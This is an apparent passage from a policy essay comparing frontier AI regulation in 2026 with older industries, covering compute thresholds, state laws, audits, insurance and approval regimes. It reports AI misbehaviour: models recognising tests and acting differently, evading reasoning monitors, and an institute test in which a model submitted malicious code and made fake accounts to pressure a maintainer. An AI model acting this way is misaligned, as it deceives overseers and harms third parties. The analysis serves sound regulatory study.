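Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, accepts that law is slower than AI but draws the opposite conclusion from Dickinson's. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a day to say hello. Amodei wrote that in the several years Congress can take to pass a law, AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. He also conceded that nobody had known what form AI's effects would take, which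 made good policy hard to design even for people who wanted it. This is the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma, and it supports part of what the opponents of SB 1047 had said.

Dickinson and Amodei disagree about whether it is worse to regulate too early or too late. A bad early rule may stay in force for decades, but a late rule is useless if the harm is sudden and irreversible.

In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. American airlines had asked for rules in the 1920s because they expected them to help the industry grow,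 but Amodei was asking for rules that would slow Anthropic's main work.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with principles for a law. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists the main proposals:

- compulsory risk assessments and independent audits, with outside evaluators working inside the companies;
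- a government power to block training or releases;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on 1 December that these proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. The next day, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI's leaders said that developers should prove their safety measures before building more capable systems. That would put the burden of proof on developers, whereas American law did not put it on the makers of most chemicals.

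David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the same suspicion, that the companies want to block new competitors. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he prefers product liability to a system of government approval. None of these objections depends on AI being hard to understand.

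The suspicion of capture is reasonable, because established boiler makers also campaigned for rules that would have shut out cheap competitors. One way to test it is to ask whom a proposed rule would burden. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wants to lower the compute threshold for large developers' models to 10²⁵ operations. He expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A rule limited to large developers would also spare new competitors. The waiting period is more ambiguous, because it would delay Anthropic but could also help the leading companies keep their lead if it applied to everyone equally.

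In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts Amodei for a similar reason but wants nearly the opposite of what Sacks wants. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. But Karpf also thinks a race among companies with few constraints is likely to end badly, and objects to letting the industry police itself.

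In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to transform society and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, legislators have more time than the progress of the models suggests, because the law has to keep up with how people use AI. This reassurance is weaker for AI that does AI research, a prospect they take seriously, because a developer can use it without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. They want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Some work on resilience does not require understanding a model. A hospital with good backups, for example, can recover from a cyberattack whether a person or an AI system carried it out.

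### Compute thresholds

Legislators needed a way to say which models were powerful enough to regulate, and several chose a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations in training. A common estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, takes about 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 25,000 chips would need about four months. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training begins, and few small companies can afford that many.

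| Rule | Training operations | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order, 2023 (revoked in 2025) | More than 10²⁶ | A lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | More than 10²⁵ | The European Commission can also designate smaller models |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million |
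| California's SB 53, 2025 | More than 10²⁶ | Heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | More than 10²⁶ | Developer's revenue above $500 million |

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the new law kept the earlier bill's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations than that. Kaplan credits rapid improvement in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

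*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure includes the later stages of training. SB 53 counts those stages too. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models exceeded the threshold. But a model below the threshold is not a frontier model under SB 53, however capable it is. McCandlish said that relying on the threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

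In SB 53's first year in force, its compute threshold missed some of the most capable models, which were the ones legislators most wanted to cover. The people who warned that technical change would overtake the rules were therefore right about this threshold. The Locomotive Acts had failed in the opposite way, by covering light cars that Parliament did not have in mind.

Letting officials revise the threshold is a partial answer. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. In California, the legislature has to amend SB 53, although from 2027 a state department must recommend updates every year. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold, but only from January 2027, too late for the Claude models of 2026. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenfold reduction. If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given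 level of ability by two-thirds each year, that reduction would make up for only about two years of progress.

Regulators could instead measure the model itself. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 2 bits per token, and raising that probability to one half lowers the loss to 1 bit. A developer would cross each limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The proposal resembles the adaptive cap on growth that Koh and Sanguanmoo found best in theory, and loss could be the measure of growth that such a cap needs.

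Kaplan welcomes the idea but warns that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but a lower score, 137 to 149. The two companies measure loss on different text, and the tests behind the index used different settings, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability, and attributed this to reasoning models, which depend heavily on reinforcement learning.

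Loss can also exaggerate progress. Radar Digital reports an estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, with no equivalent acceleration in measured ability. A limit on loss alone would also encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, much as banks adjusted their assets to suit whichever measure of capital regulators used.

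Anthropic prefers to combine tests of a finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successors. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. These measures reflect the danger more directly than a count of training operations. But a model may be able to affect its test results, which it cannot do with the number of operations used to train it.

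### Models that nobody can fully explain

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the activity inside it. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding, dividing a model into components and describing how they work together, but this has proved difficult. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team has shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text have made more progress. Anthropic uses them in some of its monitors, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

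Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

An easier way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this method is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

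This evidence supports Howell's claim and weakens Schmidt's, because the makers do not fully understand their models either. They do know much more than governments about how they train and use the models, and they have commercial reasons to keep this secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators with extensive access studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. Giving public officials a right to see such evidence would reduce the information asymmetry, but it would not explain what neither the makers nor outside evaluators understand.

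Regulators have managed before without fully understanding a technology, as with the pressure test for steamboat boilers and the hardware safeguards on the Therac-25. Similarly, a developer can deny an AI agent permission to delete files or send money, so that it cannot easily do either, regardless of how it works internally.

The comparison with boilers has limits. Inspectors could test a boiler against the pressure that might burst it, but no single test covers everything a general-purpose model might do. Unlike a boiler, a model might also look for a way around its safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", a very high level on its scale of cybersecurity abilities, and a model that is good at finding flaws in software may find one in the software that confines it.

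### Models that recognise tests

A boiler behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model may notice clues that it is being tested, such as an invented company or a suspiciously convenient chance to cheat, and change its behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's safety tests, states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness of being tested than GPT-6 Astra. In most tests of whether they behave as intended, the two models performed about the same.

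Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical review of the report, argues that similar scores may therefore mean that safety is getting worse. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers will then see misbehaviour only 0.1% of the time:

observed rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

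If the next model recognises 95% of tests and testers again observe a rate of 0.1%, its real rate is 2%, twice as high as before. This calculation assumes that recognising a test always makes the model behave well. A model can notice a test and still act as it would have anyway, so signs of awareness do not prove that the scores are wrong.

Machines that recognised tests existed before frontier AI. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to run their pollution controls fully only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software and could have told regulators what it did, whereas an AI developer may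 not know what its model treats as a sign of a test.

The same remedy can still help. A developer can build tests from real tasks, so that they contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. It can also check samples of the model's behaviour in ordinary use, much as engineers in Gujarat returned unannounced to repeat auditors' measurements. Checks on ordinary use come too late to prevent harm that a model could do the first time someone uses it. Researchers can also suppress the internal activity that seems to represent being in a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. The method works only if researchers find the right activity, which depends on the quality of their interpretability tools.

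Monitoring a model's actions as well as its written reasoning can also catch misconduct that tests missed. OpenAI reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. Mowshowitz accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he expects monitoring of reasoning to lose most of its value soon.

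## What has been tried on frontier AI, and which conditions carry over

Outsiders can judge how well a company monitors its models only if the company tells them how it does so and what problems it has found. American law on frontier AI therefore mostly requires companies to document things. By December 2026, three states had passed such laws, none of which lets an official stop a release. The European Union has broader rules, but some of the standards needed to support them do not exist yet. Most other measures are voluntary or still proposals.

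### Published plans and incident reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies mainly to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. When these developers release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and how far outsiders took part.

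Massachusetts required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans but did not require them to follow those plans. California's act improves on this by allowing the state to fine a large AI developer that breaks its own plan. But the act sets no level of safety that the plan must reach, so a developer can lower its risk of a fine by promising little. It can also weaken its plan, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

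New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and then replaced the text with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported the governor's signature in March. Illinois followed in July, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template. AI developers have largely avoided the differing state rules that boiler makers once faced. But the states also copied a compute threshold that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below.

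The main differences appear in the statutes and in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026):

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with plans and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
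| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| First yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

What starts a reporting deadline may matter more than how long the deadline is. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. AECL kept insisting that the Therac-25 could not overdose anyone. A company that certain might never "discover" an incident, so California's deadline might never start.

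Few events count as reportable incidents. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, so the theft of even the most dangerous model's parameters would not have to be reported unless someone was hurt as a result. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to evade control, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some of the categories to cases of actual harm and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million.

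People in aviation learned a great deal from near misses and from published findings that identified what had gone wrong. The three state laws don't cover most near misses. They also exempt incident reports from public-records requests and provide only for a yearly summary that combines the cases and omits names. The Aeronautics Branch published totals in the 1920s, but an airline could not learn from them which part of an engine to check. There is a better reason for secrecy with AI than there was with air crashes, because a full account of how a model helped someone make a weapon could help the next person, but that reason would not apply to every incident.

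In 1934 Congress also barred litigants from using accident findings in court, so that witnesses would speak freely. The California and New York laws do not include this protection, so a developer's lawyers have a reason to reveal as little as possible. Both laws require only "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

Employees may reveal more, and California protects some who do. Frontier developers there may not punish staff who work on serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous reporting channel and update them monthly on any investigation. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Illinois has similar protections. Both states' laws resemble NASA's confidential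 reporting scheme for aviation, but any pilot or mechanic can use that scheme, while these laws give less protection to AI engineers outside safety work.

The Toxics Release Inventory used a common unit, the pound, and researchers could compare its figures with readings from air monitors. AI developers choose their own tests and danger levels, so two companies' summaries may not be comparable. Outsiders can test a released model, but not one that a company uses only internally. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. None of the three laws specifically requires developers to report how much people use a model, and without that figure nobody can calculate a rate from a count of incidents.

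The penalties are small. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but California and New York set no fine if they don't.

New York has come closest to creating a regulator. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will register large developers, charge them for its running costs and fine them $1,000 a day for failing to register. The office can also write rules and ask for more information without new legislation, much as the steamboat inspectors could after 1852, but its usefulness will depend on whom it hires.

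### Audits that the developer pays for

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must judge whether the company has substantially complied with the act, explain any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to give an opinion on whether the models are safe.

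In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but an auditor who reports unfavorable results could still lose the client, which was the conflict that mattered in Gujarat. Illinois has adopted none of the reforms tested there, such as random assignment of auditors and unannounced repeat measurements.

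Repeating the auditor's work would be difficult anyway. The auditor has a right to see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, without taking notes or copies. The state then receives a redacted report. These restrictions have a legitimate purpose, since an auditor's laptop would be an attractive target for spies, but they leave an official who doubts a finding with little to check it against.

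Qualified auditors will also be scarce. Latham & Watkins says that financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. In a hypothetical market with six large developers and three auditors, each auditor would have two clients and could lose half its business by offending one. Random assignment worked among 473 plants in Gujarat, but it would do less in so small a market. Illinois could still have a public body appoint auditors for several years at a time and pay them from a common fund. The state already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering the act.

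Outside reviews can be useful even when they are voluntary. METR's review of OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps, and OpenAI then widened its coverage.

### The European code and the missing standards

When American states began adopting ASME's boiler code, engineers had already written it, drawing on decades of explosions. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before anyone had written the detailed standards that much of it relies on.

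For general-purpose models, independent experts filled the gap with a code of practice, published in July 2025 after consultation with about a thousand participants. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and focuses on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs must give the European Commission's AI Office a safety plan and a report on each model, and must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Unlike the American laws, the code requires signatories to report the theft of a model's parameters even if nobody has been injured.

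Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that stays out must show the Commission in some other way that it meets its legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Better knowledge of the models would not answer that objection, because it is about law. The act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose them on these developers.

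The code is management-based, and developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. ASME could require a butt joint because engineers knew how lap joints failed. Nobody yet knows enough to write many such rules for a frontier model.

The lack of standards did more harm to the act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline and have still not finished the set. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for most of these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts, it postponed the duties from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

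Companies had rightly complained that they could not prepare for requirements whose details did not exist. That was a reason to finish the standards. The postponement gives the committees time to do so, but people affected by these systems will wait longer for protection.

### Government testing

The Franklin Institute could build and burst its own boilers with a small public grant. Training a frontier model costs far more than a public laboratory can usually spend. Government researchers can experiment freely on models that anyone may download, but they need the developers' permission to experiment on the most capable models.

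Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute tests models by agreement with their makers and has no legal power to demand access. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have submitted models to the center, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). These bodies are a good answer to the claim that only the makers understand their models, as long as the makers keep cooperating.

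In October 2026 the British institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about an accident in one of its own tests. In July it had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

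Investigators then replayed the scenario and changed one thing at a time. The model attacked just as often when they told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When they asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

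This is close to what the best accident investigators did in older industries. The institute could reproduce the failure, as Fritz Hager did with the Therac-25, and publication let other laboratories learn from an embarrassing mistake. But the institute was investigating itself, whereas American aviation has a separate board to investigate accidents. Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident, which gave readers a second account, but neither organization was disinterested.

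California's law would probably not have required anyone to report the incident, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived a stranger rather than its developer.

American policy has moved towards testing in private. In June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which required officials to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to qualify. Developers may then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they offer it to other trusted partners.

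The president had rejected a broader draft in May. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that calls from David Sacks and technology leaders preceded the change. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, acknowledges that some may disagree with the 30-day period but calls a voluntary framework a workable starting point. The signed order rules out using the scheme as authority for compulsory licensing and criticises "overly burdensome regulation". Its stated objection is that such regulation hinders innovation, and it does not claim that officials cannot understand AI.

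Secrecy is useful here because a published test of hacking ability could guide attackers or help developers train models to pass it. But the Franklin Institute's findings did little good while so few people had read them, and classified results may reach even fewer of the people who could use them. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so access will depend largely on how broadly officials interpret that phrase.

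### Safety cases without a regulator

Several researchers have proposed that developers write safety cases, as North Sea oil companies must. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe four arguments a developer could make:

- the model is not capable of causing a catastrophe;
- safeguards would stop it even if it tried;
- it could cause a catastrophe but would not try to;
- trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

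The first argument is the easiest to test and the first to fail as models improve. A developer could once show that its model was too weak at hacking to do serious damage. OpenAI can hardly argue this about GPT-6.2 Astra, because it rated the model's cybersecurity abilities "Critical". It has to rely more on safeguards, and evidence that they work is harder to judge when the model may recognise a test. Interpretability might one day support the third argument, but current tools are not reliable enough. The fourth argument relies on advisers, who would themselves have to be shown to be trustworthy.

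An oil company can estimate how often a gas pipe leaks because many similar pipes have leaked. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so any figure such as "once in 500 years" would be mostly judgement. A safety case could still set out the assumptions and the evidence for each, so that a critical reader could see which assumptions to challenge.

North Sea safety cases worked because HSE employed specialists who read them and could refuse to let a platform run. The closest equivalent for frontier AI is the report the European code requires for each model, in which the developer must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office can question the report and later require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, but the developer does not need the office to accept the report before release. American developers can publish similar documents, but nobody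 in the US government has HSE's power to reject them, and the Nimrod crash showed the danger of that.

### Insurance without loss data

Hartford Steam Boiler used insurance to make owners repair their boilers. Some law scholars want to make insurance compulsory for AI developers, so that insurers would inspect their safeguards and charge careless companies more. A few specialist firms already combine audits with cover for businesses that use AI agents. But in late 2025 several large American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

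Insurers set prices from past losses, and frontier AI has no record of catastrophic ones. State incident reports may eventually supply some data, but they are confidential and leave out most near misses. More data would not solve the problem that thousands of customers may run the same model and suffer from the same flaw on the same day, whereas boilers usually explode one at a time.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 customers, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10,000 in a year. It can expect ten claims a year, or $100,000. If each customer pays $20 a year, the premiums cover twenty claims, and if the losses are independent, claims will exceed that in only about one year in 600. Now suppose that a single flaw causes all the losses, again with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year. The expected cost is still $100,000 a year, but if the losses happen, the insurer will owe $100 million at once,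 which is 500 years of premiums.

Private insurers had a similar shortage of data on nuclear power in 1957 and would cover only $60 million per plant. Congress added up to $500 million of government cover and capped operators' liability. Later it required operators to pay into a shared fund after any large accident. Governments could do the same for AI, and a shared fund would give developers a reason to watch one another, as nuclear operators do. But a cap on liability weakens each company's reason to be careful, so such insurance would compensate victims more reliably than it would prevent disasters.

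### Approval before release

Disclosure, insurance and lawsuits mostly take effect after something has gone wrong. Approval puts the burden of proof on the maker before the public is exposed, which makes it attractive for preventing sudden and irreversible harm. It also produces evidence, because companies will pay for tests if they can't sell without them.

The best-known success involved a danger the regulator had not identified. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, and Frances Kelsey of the FDA, who was worried about nerve damage, kept asking for better safety data. She had still not approved the drug when doctors in Europe linked it to severe birth defects, and most American families escaped harm. But the company had already given it to more than a thousand doctors for what it called research, and some American children were harmed. A rule that covers only general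 release can miss widespread use before then.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine whether approval regulation would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as licensing that depends at least partly on a required minimum of experiments. They doubt that a simple version would fit.

Unlike a drug, which is a fixed molecule, an AI model changes when its developer trains it further or a customer connects it to new tools, so the product is hard to define. Aviation regulators partly solve this problem by requiring manufacturers to seek approval for changes to a certified design. But regulators can easily overlook a change that looks minor, as happened with MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, and AI developers change their products far more often than Boeing does.

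Nobody can list all the important outcomes of frontier AI or give them reliable probabilities, whereas a clinical trial can measure how often a known side effect occurs and reveal unexpected ones among the patients. Harm from AI may also reach people who never used the product, and responsibility is divided among the developer, the companies that adapt the model and the people who use it. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve the tests.

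The uncertainty is the most serious of these difficulties. An approval system needs a test that can distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Without one, a regulator may reject harmless models or certify dangerous ones and falsely reassure everyone. Even without such a test, a regulator could approve a small release first and allow a larger one if nothing alarming happened, much as clinical trials expand gradually. This would work for harm that shows up in limited use, but not for a model that could do irreversible damage the first time someone used it.

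Approval before release also doesn't cover models that a company uses only for its own research. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* points to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who have offices at nuclear plants but report to administrators elsewhere. An inspector inside an AI company could see such internal use. But the article warns that a few companies employ most of the relevant experts, so the usual conflict-of-interest rules may not keep inspectors independent. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside the companies would face the same problem.

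### Two reviews of other industries

Two research organisations have looked for lessons more systematically. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), written for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, draws on expert studies of British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions. It acknowledges that AI is complex, unpredictable, changeable and opaque, but argues that other regulated industries share many of these features.

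Smakman and Davies conclude that voluntary schemes cannot replace a regulator with real powers, and the evidence on Responsible Care supports this. They also conclude that regulators and independent bodies should lead the design of safety measures, and that giving a regulator a second duty to promote innovation can weaken safety without much public benefit. The Aeronautics Branch had both duties, and its secrecy about crashes suited the industry it promoted. Smakman and Davies recommend monitoring AI after it goes on sale, although they admit that such monitoring has worked poorly in some sectors.

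The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, scored federal agencies on five measures in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024). The measures were the number of words in an agency's regulations that impose restrictions, the number that refer to risk assessment, the number that refer to uncertainty, the share of staff with doctorates, and large fines against big companies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the EPA scored highest with 1.0, followed by the Federal Reserve with 0.54. The average was 0.03.

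Anderson-Samways and colleagues intend the scores to help researchers choose case studies, and they warn against reading them as endorsements. The warning is necessary, since the EPA leads the list yet for decades could not ban asbestos. The FDA scores zero for assessing uncertainty, though uncertainty about side effects is a main reason for requiring drug trials. A sixth measure would have covered rare disasters, the subject most relevant to frontier AI, but the team dropped it because they could not get valid results.

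Neither review measures whether a rule reduced harm compared with what would have happened without it. Smakman and Davies offer more practical advice because they ask how regulators work and what goes wrong. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cover far more agencies, which makes it harder to pick only convenient examples. Both reviews point to financial regulation as a useful precedent, and its record with internal models suggests that its failures deserve as much study as its methods.

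The table sets each answer beside the condition that helped it work elsewhere.

| Answer | What helped it work elsewhere | State in December 2026 | Does the condition hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandated disclosure | A common unit that outsiders could check | In force in California; New York and Illinois start in 2027 | Not yet, because developers choose their own tests |
| Incident reports | Near misses, detailed findings and protection for witnesses | Compulsory in California and the EU | Only partly; the state laws omit most near misses |
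| Third-party audits | Auditors whom the firm did not choose or pay, and repeat checks | Compulsory in Illinois from 2028 | No |
| Standards | Long experience of failures and a finished text | EU code in use; European standards unfinished | Only partly |
| Government research and testing | Freedom to experiment and publish | Voluntary in Britain and the United States | Partly, while developers grant access |
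| Safety cases | An expert reader with power to refuse | Proposals, and model reports to the EU's AI Office | Partly in the EU, but not in the United States |
| Insurance | Many separate losses from which to set a price | A small market, with some insurers seeking exclusions | No |
| Approval before release | A stable product and a meaningful test | Proposals only | Not yet |
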